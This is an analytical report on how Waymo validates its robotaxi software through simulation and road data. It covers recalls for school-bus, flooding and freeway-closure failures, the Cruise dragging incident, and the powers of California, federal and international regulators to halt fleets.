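To test the software fairly in an old crash, Scanlon and colleagues shifted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the original driver was going 20 miles an hour over the limit, a Waymo car that kept to the limit would arrive later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. They also made the test harder by having the other driver do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

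The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four others less severe. In one of those four, the human driver was going 51 miles an hour when a vehicle turned left across the road and they collided. The simulated Waymo car had slowed to 29. The other three crashes were unchanged because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

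The 52 successes required little special skill. The human drivers had mostly run red lights, turned without a large enough gap or drifted out of their lane, and a car that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes. Avoiding them is still a benefit, since these errors killed people. But as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, replaying crashes that all began with human mistakes can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

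The simulated streets were also simpler than real ones. Police records rarely showed what other traffic was present, so the simulation mostly lacked vehicles that might have blocked the car's view. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and the road was dry in every case where the records gave its condition.

### An attentive driver as the standard

Police had reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is a low standard. A follow-up paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), compared the software with a simulated driver who is always sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its reaction time, which Waymo based on real drivers, depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent.

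Only 16 of the Chandler cases required the Waymo car to brake hard or swerve. The software prevented 12 of those crashes, and the model of an attentive driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the model reduced it by 84 percent. With only 16 cases, a difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better than an attentive person, but the results suggest that it is at least comparable.

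Waymo applied the same standard on a much larger scale before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a delivery truck. Waymo staged many of these scenes on a test track, recorded them with a car's sensors, then changed speeds or positions in simulation to make them more dangerous.

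The engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver in each group, so that good results with cars couldn't offset bad ones with cyclists. The model driver had an advantage over any real person because it tried braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counted whichever worked best.

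The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions it had. Waymo chose the scenarios, set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. Passing also involved some interpretation. In one group of pedestrian crossings, a new release collided more often than the previous one. Waymo found that the new software braked earlier and harder where the old software had passed the pedestrian without hitting them. The company considered the new behavior more cautious and did no further testing because the release still met the standard.

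Waymo also checked how complete its set of test scenarios was, using its simulations of what would have happened if test drivers hadn't taken over. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which someone else had started the conflict and found that the test set didn't cover 106 of them (25 percent). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing events.

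This is one of the few published measurements of how much real driving a simulated test set missed. Kusano and colleagues see it as evidence that the set covered most conflicts and that road testing could fill the gaps. Both conclusions are fair, but a quarter is a lot to miss for a company that had by then tested on roads for more than ten years. The figure doesn't show how common or how harmful the missing situations are, because Waymo doesn't weight these scenarios by frequency.

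The tests deliberately leave out failures of the car itself, such as a broken sensor, which Waymo examines by other methods. They also start from a surprising action by somebody else, so they don't cover a driverless car that breaks a traffic law on an otherwise calm street.

### Crash rates on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it includes in its safety comparison. It drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares how many crashes it had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

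Waymo claims an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, or 841 fewer crashes. The human rate would have produced about 1,026 crashes (841 divided by 0.82), so Waymo's cars must have had about 185. The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The last column below shows how far chance alone could move each result, with 95 percent confidence, if the human rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
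|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82 percent | 79 to 84 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82 percent | 78 to 86 percent |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. The larger uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair, which the table can't show.

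Studies that use other measures also favor Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, from Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with only recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

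The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas combined, but a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin.

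Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also depends on which outcome is measured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study, over 7.1 million miles, in which the rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80 percent lower than for human drivers, but the rate of police-reported crashes was only 55 percent lower. In June 2025, Waymo changed its safety page to focus on the most severe outcomes. These matter most to the public, but they are also the outcomes on which Waymo's cars compare best with human drivers.

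Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). An edition of Waymo's safety page with data through December 2025 uses human crash rates for surface streets, which are a poor guide to how the cars compare on freeways. Crash data also leave out some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a reposted Verge article, which adds that such incidents rarely appear in the crash reports companies file with the federal government.

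Road crash data provide a modest check on the Chandler replays. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also cites a later Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, that divided crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. In the replays, the software had avoided 53 of 57 intersection crashes and all six single-vehicle crashes. But the replays were of fatal crashes, and the road record can't yet confirm a reduction in deaths, because at the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 271 million miles.

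None of this shows that simulation made the cars safe. A car that is never driven drunk or distracted and never runs red lights should do well at intersections however its developer tested it. Waymo's cars also have sensors that cover every direction, and the company decides where and in what weather they drive. To isolate the contribution of simulation, a researcher would need to check whether software versions that scored badly in simulation crashed more on the road than versions that scored well. Waymo tries not to deploy the versions that score badly, so the comparison can't be made from its road record. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company says that neither simulation nor driving is enough by itself to judge readiness confidently.

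### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers have to wait. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses between May and November 11, 2025. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast video of one such car in September and that NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

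The Austin school district counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a student was still in the road. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports an average of 1.5 violations a week there as of November 20. The district issued its twentieth citation on December 1 and then published its videos. Four days later, Waymo announced that it would file a recall.

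According to Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the violations happened because the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The cars' sensors were working, and Waymo knew of no collisions.

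School buses are as foreseeable as any hazard on American roads, and Waymo had written special behavior for them. The fault came from a conflict between two sensible rules, one to wait for a school bus and one to avoid obstructing it. A simulator can expose such a conflict without photorealistic images, but the scene must keep the car waiting long enough for the second rule to take over, and the scoring must count leaving early as a failure. Waymo's published collision tests measure only contacts and serious injuries, so a car that illegally passed a bus without hitting anyone would score the same as one that waited.

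It isn't clear whether Waymo tested that scene before release. The examples that Kusano and colleagues give from their 13,000 scenarios include no school buses, but they didn't intend a complete list. Waymo also has other tests, and it may have simulated a stopped bus many times without recreating the moment when a car's software determines that the car is in the way.

According to Waymo, a software release on August 20, 2025 introduced the defect, and a release on November 5 fixed it, reaching every affected car by November 17. But if the first Atlanta case happened in May, as reported, the August release can't have caused it, so either an earlier version had the same fault or something else also caused the cars to pass buses.

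Reports also differ on how many incidents followed the update. Austin's school district counted five, but Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, cites at least one after November 17. Both counts can be correct, because the update took nearly two weeks to reach the whole fleet and some of the cars in the five incidents may not have received it yet.

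Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In his statement to KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025), chief safety officer Mauricio Peña didn't say how Waymo measured this, how many stopped buses the measurement included, or whether engineers tested the update in simulation, on a track or on the road. The passages quoted from the recall documents don't describe any tests either.

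More violations followed, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether an earlier remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to identify the cause of the later incidents, which may differ from that of the earlier ones.

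These incidents are strong evidence that the repair was incomplete. They don't rule out that it helped, because the period after the repair was about twice as long as the period before it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, because a fleet that still committed violations at random, at an average of 1.5 a week, would have only about a 5 percent chance of going two school weeks without one. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, so there may have been more violations than citations.

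### Flooded roads

Waymo began service in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In April, one of its cars became stranded in floodwater there. On April 20, another drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the recall notice says that the second car detected the flooded road but continued at a reduced speed.

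As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. It may have been unable to judge the water's depth, which is harder than recognising a stop arm. A shallow puddle and a washed-out road can look alike from the front, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be impractical in the rain.

The danger was foreseeable, both in general and on that day. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area and that the airport received 4.42 inches of rain. Waymo's world model had also simulated a flooded cul-de-sac in February. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether it tested its driving software in such scenes before the San Antonio incidents, or what the software had to do to pass.

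ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still relying on a stopgap of tighter weather limits and updated maps when it recalled 3,791 cars in May. The stopgap didn't prevent several Waymo cars from getting stranded on flooded roads in Atlanta later that month, according to RecentlyHeard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations*. One was carrying a journalist from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and got stuck more than once. The permanent repair didn't exist yet, so the incident tested the weather and location restrictions. Such restrictions work only if someone can predict where water will collect, and rain doesn't always fall where forecasters expect it.

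CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes what Waymo had changed by September, when it resumed rides in the city. Weather alerts responded faster to heavy rain, and new software made the cars better at detecting floodwater and changing course. The cars had first driven around San Antonio for a few weeks without customers. This is more than the public learned about the school-bus update, but unless a flood occurred during those weeks, the driving isn't evidence that the software could handle one. The report doesn't mention any floods in that period or any tests in simulation.

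On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city.

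This may not have been the same failure as in San Antonio, where a car didn't stop. Stopping at the edge of deep water is what the recall called for, even if the car blocks the street, whereas stalling in the water repeats the original error. The public accounts don't make clear which happened in each case, so they aren't enough to judge whether the September software worked.

Koopman's central objection to simulation is that developers can't test situations they haven't thought of. But Waymo had already written rules for school buses and made simulated videos of floods. Its failures with them suggest that a developer can anticipate a hazard and still simulate the wrong version of it, or reward the wrong response. A longer list of rare events wouldn't correct either mistake. Outsiders could judge Waymo's repairs for both faults much better if the company published the scenes it used, the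 criteria for passing, and the results for the old and new software.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had come into the road from behind a parked car. The car slowed considerably before the impact and the child had minor injuries, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Waymo claims a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

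In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles and had 18 contacts with other road users or objects. Another 29 contacts occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if a test driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo starts each simulation from the car's recorded position and speed, runs the same software on the recorded sensor data, and checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded position.

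The Santa Monica claim requires a different kind of simulation because it replaces the software with a human driver. Engineers can rerun the software, but they have to model the person, and NIEON is the model Waymo has published for such comparisons. If Waymo used NIEON here, the result depends heavily on when the model takes over. It does so only once the danger has appeared, when the Waymo software has already set the car's speed and position.

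In an invented example, a child steps out 7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9 metres a second (about 20 miles an hour), and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Software that reacts in 0.25 seconds hits the child at about 8.5 miles an hour. The software is clearly better on these assumptions, because a human driver who starts at the same speed and needs 0.6 seconds to react hits the child at about 17 miles an hour.

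But a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, because she could see a school and a row of parked cars. If she were travelling at 7 metres a second, or about 16 miles an hour, and still needed 0.6 seconds to react, she would hit the child at about 7 miles an hour, slightly slower than the software did. At 6 metres a second she would stop in time. A model that gives the human driver the Waymo car's speed can't represent a driver who had already slowed down, so it can show that the car reacted well but not that it had approached at a sensible speed.

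Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they designed NIEON to measure only the emergency response and deliberately gave both drivers the same approach speed. They also argue that the best way to prevent a crash is to avoid getting into an emergency. Waymo's claim about Santa Monica is misleading only if people take it to mean that no reasonable driver would have done better.

Many real drivers near a school look at a phone or at another child on the pavement, but the model driver never does. The Waymo car would probably have an even larger advantage over a distracted driver at the same speed. A fairer comparison would use the reaction times of the whole range of drivers who pass that school and their actual speeds at that time of day.

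To check the claim, an investigator would need the Waymo car's approach speed, when its sensors could first have detected the child, and the reaction time and braking that Waymo gave the model. The investigator could then vary each of these to see whether the modeled human driver still did worse. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 that was still under way in November.

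## What has stopped fleets and who can order a halt

In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took all of Cruise's driverless taxis off the state's roads after one serious collision. Cruise found the cause of its car's mistake within weeks but never ran a driverless taxi service again. Waymo paused its own freeway service in May 2026 and resumed it within six weeks without having published a definite cause. That November, after a series of incidents that Waymo said injured nobody, the DMV took the company's cars off the freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other streets.

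### One collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

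Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had misjudged where the woman was and classified the impact as a collision from the side, so it tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here, as in Waymo's school bus cases, the car applied a sensible rule in a situation where following it was dangerous.

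Almost any driver might have hit the woman, since she landed in the car's lane with very little warning. Exponent was more critical of what the car did next, judging that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. A simulator that ends each run at the first contact can count collisions, but it could not have exposed this fault, because the car did the wrong thing after the collision.

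### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise employees met with several government agencies the next day. The DMV later wrote in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed at their meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

A review of this dispute by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but that internet problems may have kept them from seeing it properly. Many of Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they expected the video to make it clear. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It found no intention to deceive, but that finding deserves some caution because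 Cruise and General Motors had commissioned the review. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging, and admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

On October 24, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company could still test with a person at the wheel. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV listed the steps Cruise would have to take before applying to return.

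California had no authority over Cruise's cars in other states, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. In early November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a collision like the one in San Francisco.

Cruise therefore had an explanation and a repair about five weeks after the collision. The repair, a software update, dealt with the DMV's concern about the cars but could not resolve the charge that the company had misled the state. Cruise's chief executive resigned that month. In 2024 Cruise put some cars back on the road in other states with human drivers or supervisors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

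General Motors gave commercial reasons for closing Cruise, so the suspension alone doesn't explain the closure. But Cruise spent a year without driverless customers while still paying its engineers, and Waymo was expanding. A halt meant to last only until a repair is made can become permanent if the owner loses patience first. A 2026 California State Assembly background paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

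### Waymo restricts itself twice

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, the company had prepared with millions of freeway miles, closed-course tests and extensive simulation. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as backup.

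Five months later, Waymo cars began driving past the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. The company's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews events on the road, met on April 20, 2026, the day after five such incidents. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA doesn't give the exact scope of this restriction or its end date. It can't have covered every freeway until the problem was solved, because seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on May 18. Elliot Slade was riding through San Francisco with his fiancée that month when their Waymo entered a construction zone. He told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, and that police chased it. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighborhood.

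The committee met again on May 19 and set the stricter condition that Waymo first find and address the "root causes". Waymo could meet the April condition by keeping its cars away from known closures, without knowing why the cars had ignored the signs.

Waymo's Safety Board, a separate internal body, took up the problem on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. A week later, it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

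The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. In its amended July 2 report to NHTSA, Waymo also said that it had improved its methods for identifying planned construction zones and that its remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one. Slowing the car and giving it remote help were sensible precautions in case it missed a closure, because the original diagnosis looked uncertain from outside.

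Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and resuming freeway operations on June 25, 37 days after the May restriction. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by June 29. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the cars returned on July 29, beginning in Phoenix. The June 25 date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but Waymo's report doesn't specify.

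Waymo implied by returning to the freeways that its committee believed the root causes had been found and fixed. It published no test results, so outsiders could not check that judgment. It added freeway rides in Austin in September.

### The return of the same failure

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The company reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' summary of the recall that followed.

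Waymo's June report lists 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, compared with 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These similar counts don't show how well the repair worked, because Waymo hasn't published how many freeway closures its cars passed in either period. If they passed the same number in both, the failure rate per closure fell by only about 15 percent. If they passed three times as many in autumn, it fell by about 72 percent. Either result would mean the repair had helped without solving the problem. The spring count also leaves out some incidents, since Waymo mentions "other events" without listing them.

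Two of the autumn incidents prompted California to act. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, California Highway Patrol officers were using patrol cars to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared from the road. A Waymo drove past the slowed traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo during the incident. A video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views.

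The June software update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car had detected that it might be in a construction zone. The Highway Patrol was clearing debris on Interstate 280, so the update may not have applied there even if it worked as Waymo intended.

Accounts conflict on the date of the Burlingame incident. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) cites DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, who dates it to November 5 and the traffic break to November 6. AutoSpies' summary of the recall puts a group of three incidents on November 9, and three cars were involved at Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both incidents in the previous week. That would fit November 9 for Burlingame but contradicts the DMV's date for the traffic break, so it doesn't reliably settle the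 question.

The DMV's date is the best available for Burlingame because the agency tied it to that location. If it is right, the incidents involving the three cars are probably among the eight that Waymo counted up to November 6, and the November 9 incidents were new. Cars would then have entered closed lanes again four days after Burlingame and two days before the state acted. If the Burlingame and November 9 incidents are the same, one of the dates is wrong.

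### California's order of November 11

The DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" on November 11. It restricted both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore couldn't keep its empty cars on California freeways by calling the trips tests. The public learned of the order on November 17.

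On the day of the order, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the two Californian regions where it had offered them. Groveman said that the order followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, so the DMV was responding to the failure of those measures as well as to the latest incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

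Waymo's overall safety record did not prevent the order. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, but an average over all roads is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars may have entered only a few dozen closed lanes in total. They hit nobody, but that is little evidence of what would happen over several hundred entries.

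On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars for driving into closed freeway lanes. This recall covered Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall had covered only the fifth. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and had stopped freeway operations in the meantime.

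The hand-signal recall that Waymo filed on the same day followed a collision on May 8. A Waymo had stopped at an officer's signal, but when passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6 and filed the recall about two weeks later, more than six months after the collision.

The DMV has given no timetable for ending the freeway restriction. It also hasn't said publicly how many closures the cars must handle before they return, or whether simulation results will count, details that matter because a repair has already failed.

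### Why Cruise stayed off the road and Waymo returned

Regulators do not let a company resume driving simply because it has explained a failure. Cruise had published a specific technical cause by January 2024 but did not return quickly. When Waymo's cars went back to the freeways in June 2026, the company had offered two possible faults without saying whether one or both were responsible.

The most obvious reason for the difference is who imposed the halt. Waymo restricted its own cars in May, so its own committee could lift the restriction. Cruise needed permission from an agency that believed the company had misled it. The harm was also far greater in San Francisco, where a woman was seriously injured.

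The DMV can't inspect a driving system as thoroughly as its developer can, so it depends on the company for recordings and test results. If the company has left out an important fact even once, the DMV has less reason to trust its explanation of the cause, even if that explanation is correct. Waymo reported its freeway incidents in some detail, including how many cars were involved, and this probably made it easier for the DMV to limit its order to freeways. The DMV hasn't given that as a reason, though, and it may have limited the order because Waymo's cars looked safe enough on surface streets.

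In both cases, an order from one state led to a national halt within two days. The cars in other states ran similar software, and either company would have found it awkward to argue that a fault was dangerous in San Francisco but acceptable in Phoenix. California's DMV therefore has influence beyond its legal authority, at least over companies that depend on the state.

### Halts for other reasons

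Operators sometimes stop after a single crash without waiting for a regulator. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting how the car would move. Nobody was hurt. Zoox paused all its driverless cars while it reviewed the crash, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles. Its fleet was small and had no paying passengers at the time, so Zoox gave up much less than Waymo would by stopping half a million rides a week.

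The cars can also cause problems without hitting anything. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and the company suspended service in the city. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stalls to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo gave a narrower explanation, saying that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed.

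If Waymo's explanation is right, testing one car at one dark signal would have missed the problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes. A fault may therefore appear only when the whole fleet encounters the same conditions. Stopping new trips can solve this problem quickly, before anyone changes the software, because it reduces the number of requests.

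Floods have also led to halts limited to certain places and weather. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas after its cars entered flooded streets. The pause involved a known defect for which Waymo had already filed a recall, unlike a pause for a power cut.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber stopped its tests, and the state's governor then suspended its permission to continue. A local authority may not have that power. The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, and Waymo refused. Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles and leaves that authority with the state.

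### What California can order

California can stop a company's driverless cars because they need a state permit. The DMV may suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public, as it did with Cruise. It can also suspend one if a company misrepresents safety information. The DMV does not have to wait for an investigation to establish the cause before suspending a permit on these grounds.

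The rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026 made it easier for the agency to choose a response between a warning and a complete suspension, and the freeway order is an early example of their use. Police can also cite a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Officers previously had no ordinary way to penalise these violations because there was no driver to ticket.

The rules also let emergency officials clear driverless cars from an area during an incident. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that officials can send a company an electronic boundary, and its fleet then has two minutes to leave or avoid the area. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars stay in or enter the area risks restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

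This power suits a fire or a shooting at a fixed address. It would have been harder to use during the traffic break on Interstate 280, where the patrol cars were moving and a car at 60 miles an hour covers two miles in two minutes. In a case like that, either the car has to recognise what the officers are doing or the officers need a faster way to reach the company.

A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates taxi and passenger services, so the DMV's approval to drive in an area is not enough to start carrying passengers there. In 2026, Waymo had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan after the DMV had approved its expansion into more of Northern and Southern California (CPUC, 2026). Either agency can keep a taxi service from operating. The commission is mainly concerned with passengers, so protecting a road worker in a closed lane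 falls to the DMV.

### What federal regulators can order

NHTSA has national authority over vehicle defects, but it doesn't license ordinary robotaxi services, so it has no operating permit to suspend. Its main power is the recall. By law, a manufacturer must notify the agency when it learns of a defect and decides "in good faith" that the defect is related to safety (quoted in NBC Washington, *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*). NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself, though the manufacturer can contest the order.

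The wording leaves much of the timing to the manufacturer. In Waymo's 2025 recall over gates and chains, for example, NHTSA began asking in May 2024 about crashes. The company released a software update that November, installed it on all the affected cars by late December, and filed the recall in May 2025. At least seven low-speed crashes had occurred, none with injuries.

The June freeway recall moved much faster. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue it on June 8, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates the company's report to June 12. Waymo had no finished remedy then, and NHTSA recorded the restriction on freeway driving, which the agency had not ordered, as an interim measure.

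Recall rules require a description of the remedy more strictly than an explanation of the cause. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed its flooding recall, and NHTSA told it to supply one in an amended report. In its freeway recall, Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. NHTSA acknowledged that filing in a letter and listed further duties but did not ask for the missing explanation there, though it may have asked privately.

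After a recall, a manufacturer normally sends eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones showing how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is important when private owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, but much less useful for a robotaxi fleet. By June 29, Waymo had installed its freeway remedy on every driverless car, so the recall was complete by that measure, but the cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. To find out whether a remedy works, NHTSA has to look at what happens afterwards, as it is doing in its recall query on school buses.

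The agency also has a standing order that requires developers to report certain crashes, and it can investigate a whole fleet because of one such report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency opened its investigation of the Santa Monica collision from a single report of one injury, and that the investigation covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The investigation did not take any of them off the road.

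Because the order covers crashes, it can miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in one. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so the crash-reporting requirement alone would not have brought them to NHTSA's attention. California's new rules widen the state's reporting requirements, which may help it notice such failures earlier. Millions of people saw the video from Interstate 280 within days, but a regulator can't rely on somebody filming every incident.

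### Monitoring duties in other countries

European and United Nations rules put more emphasis on what happens after a car is approved. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer has to monitor its cars in service and report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the cars. The global rules adopted at the United Nations in June 2026 contain similar duties. The manufacturer also needs a safety management process that deals with problems found on the road.

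This resembles what Waymo's committees did in April and May, except that an outside authority would be entitled to the results. It could warn regulators earlier than a crash-reporting rule, but only if the company recognises the failure. A car that enters a closed lane because it never detected the closure may record an uneventful drive. Someone would then have to find the error another way, such as from a road agency's list of closures, a passenger's complaint or a police report.

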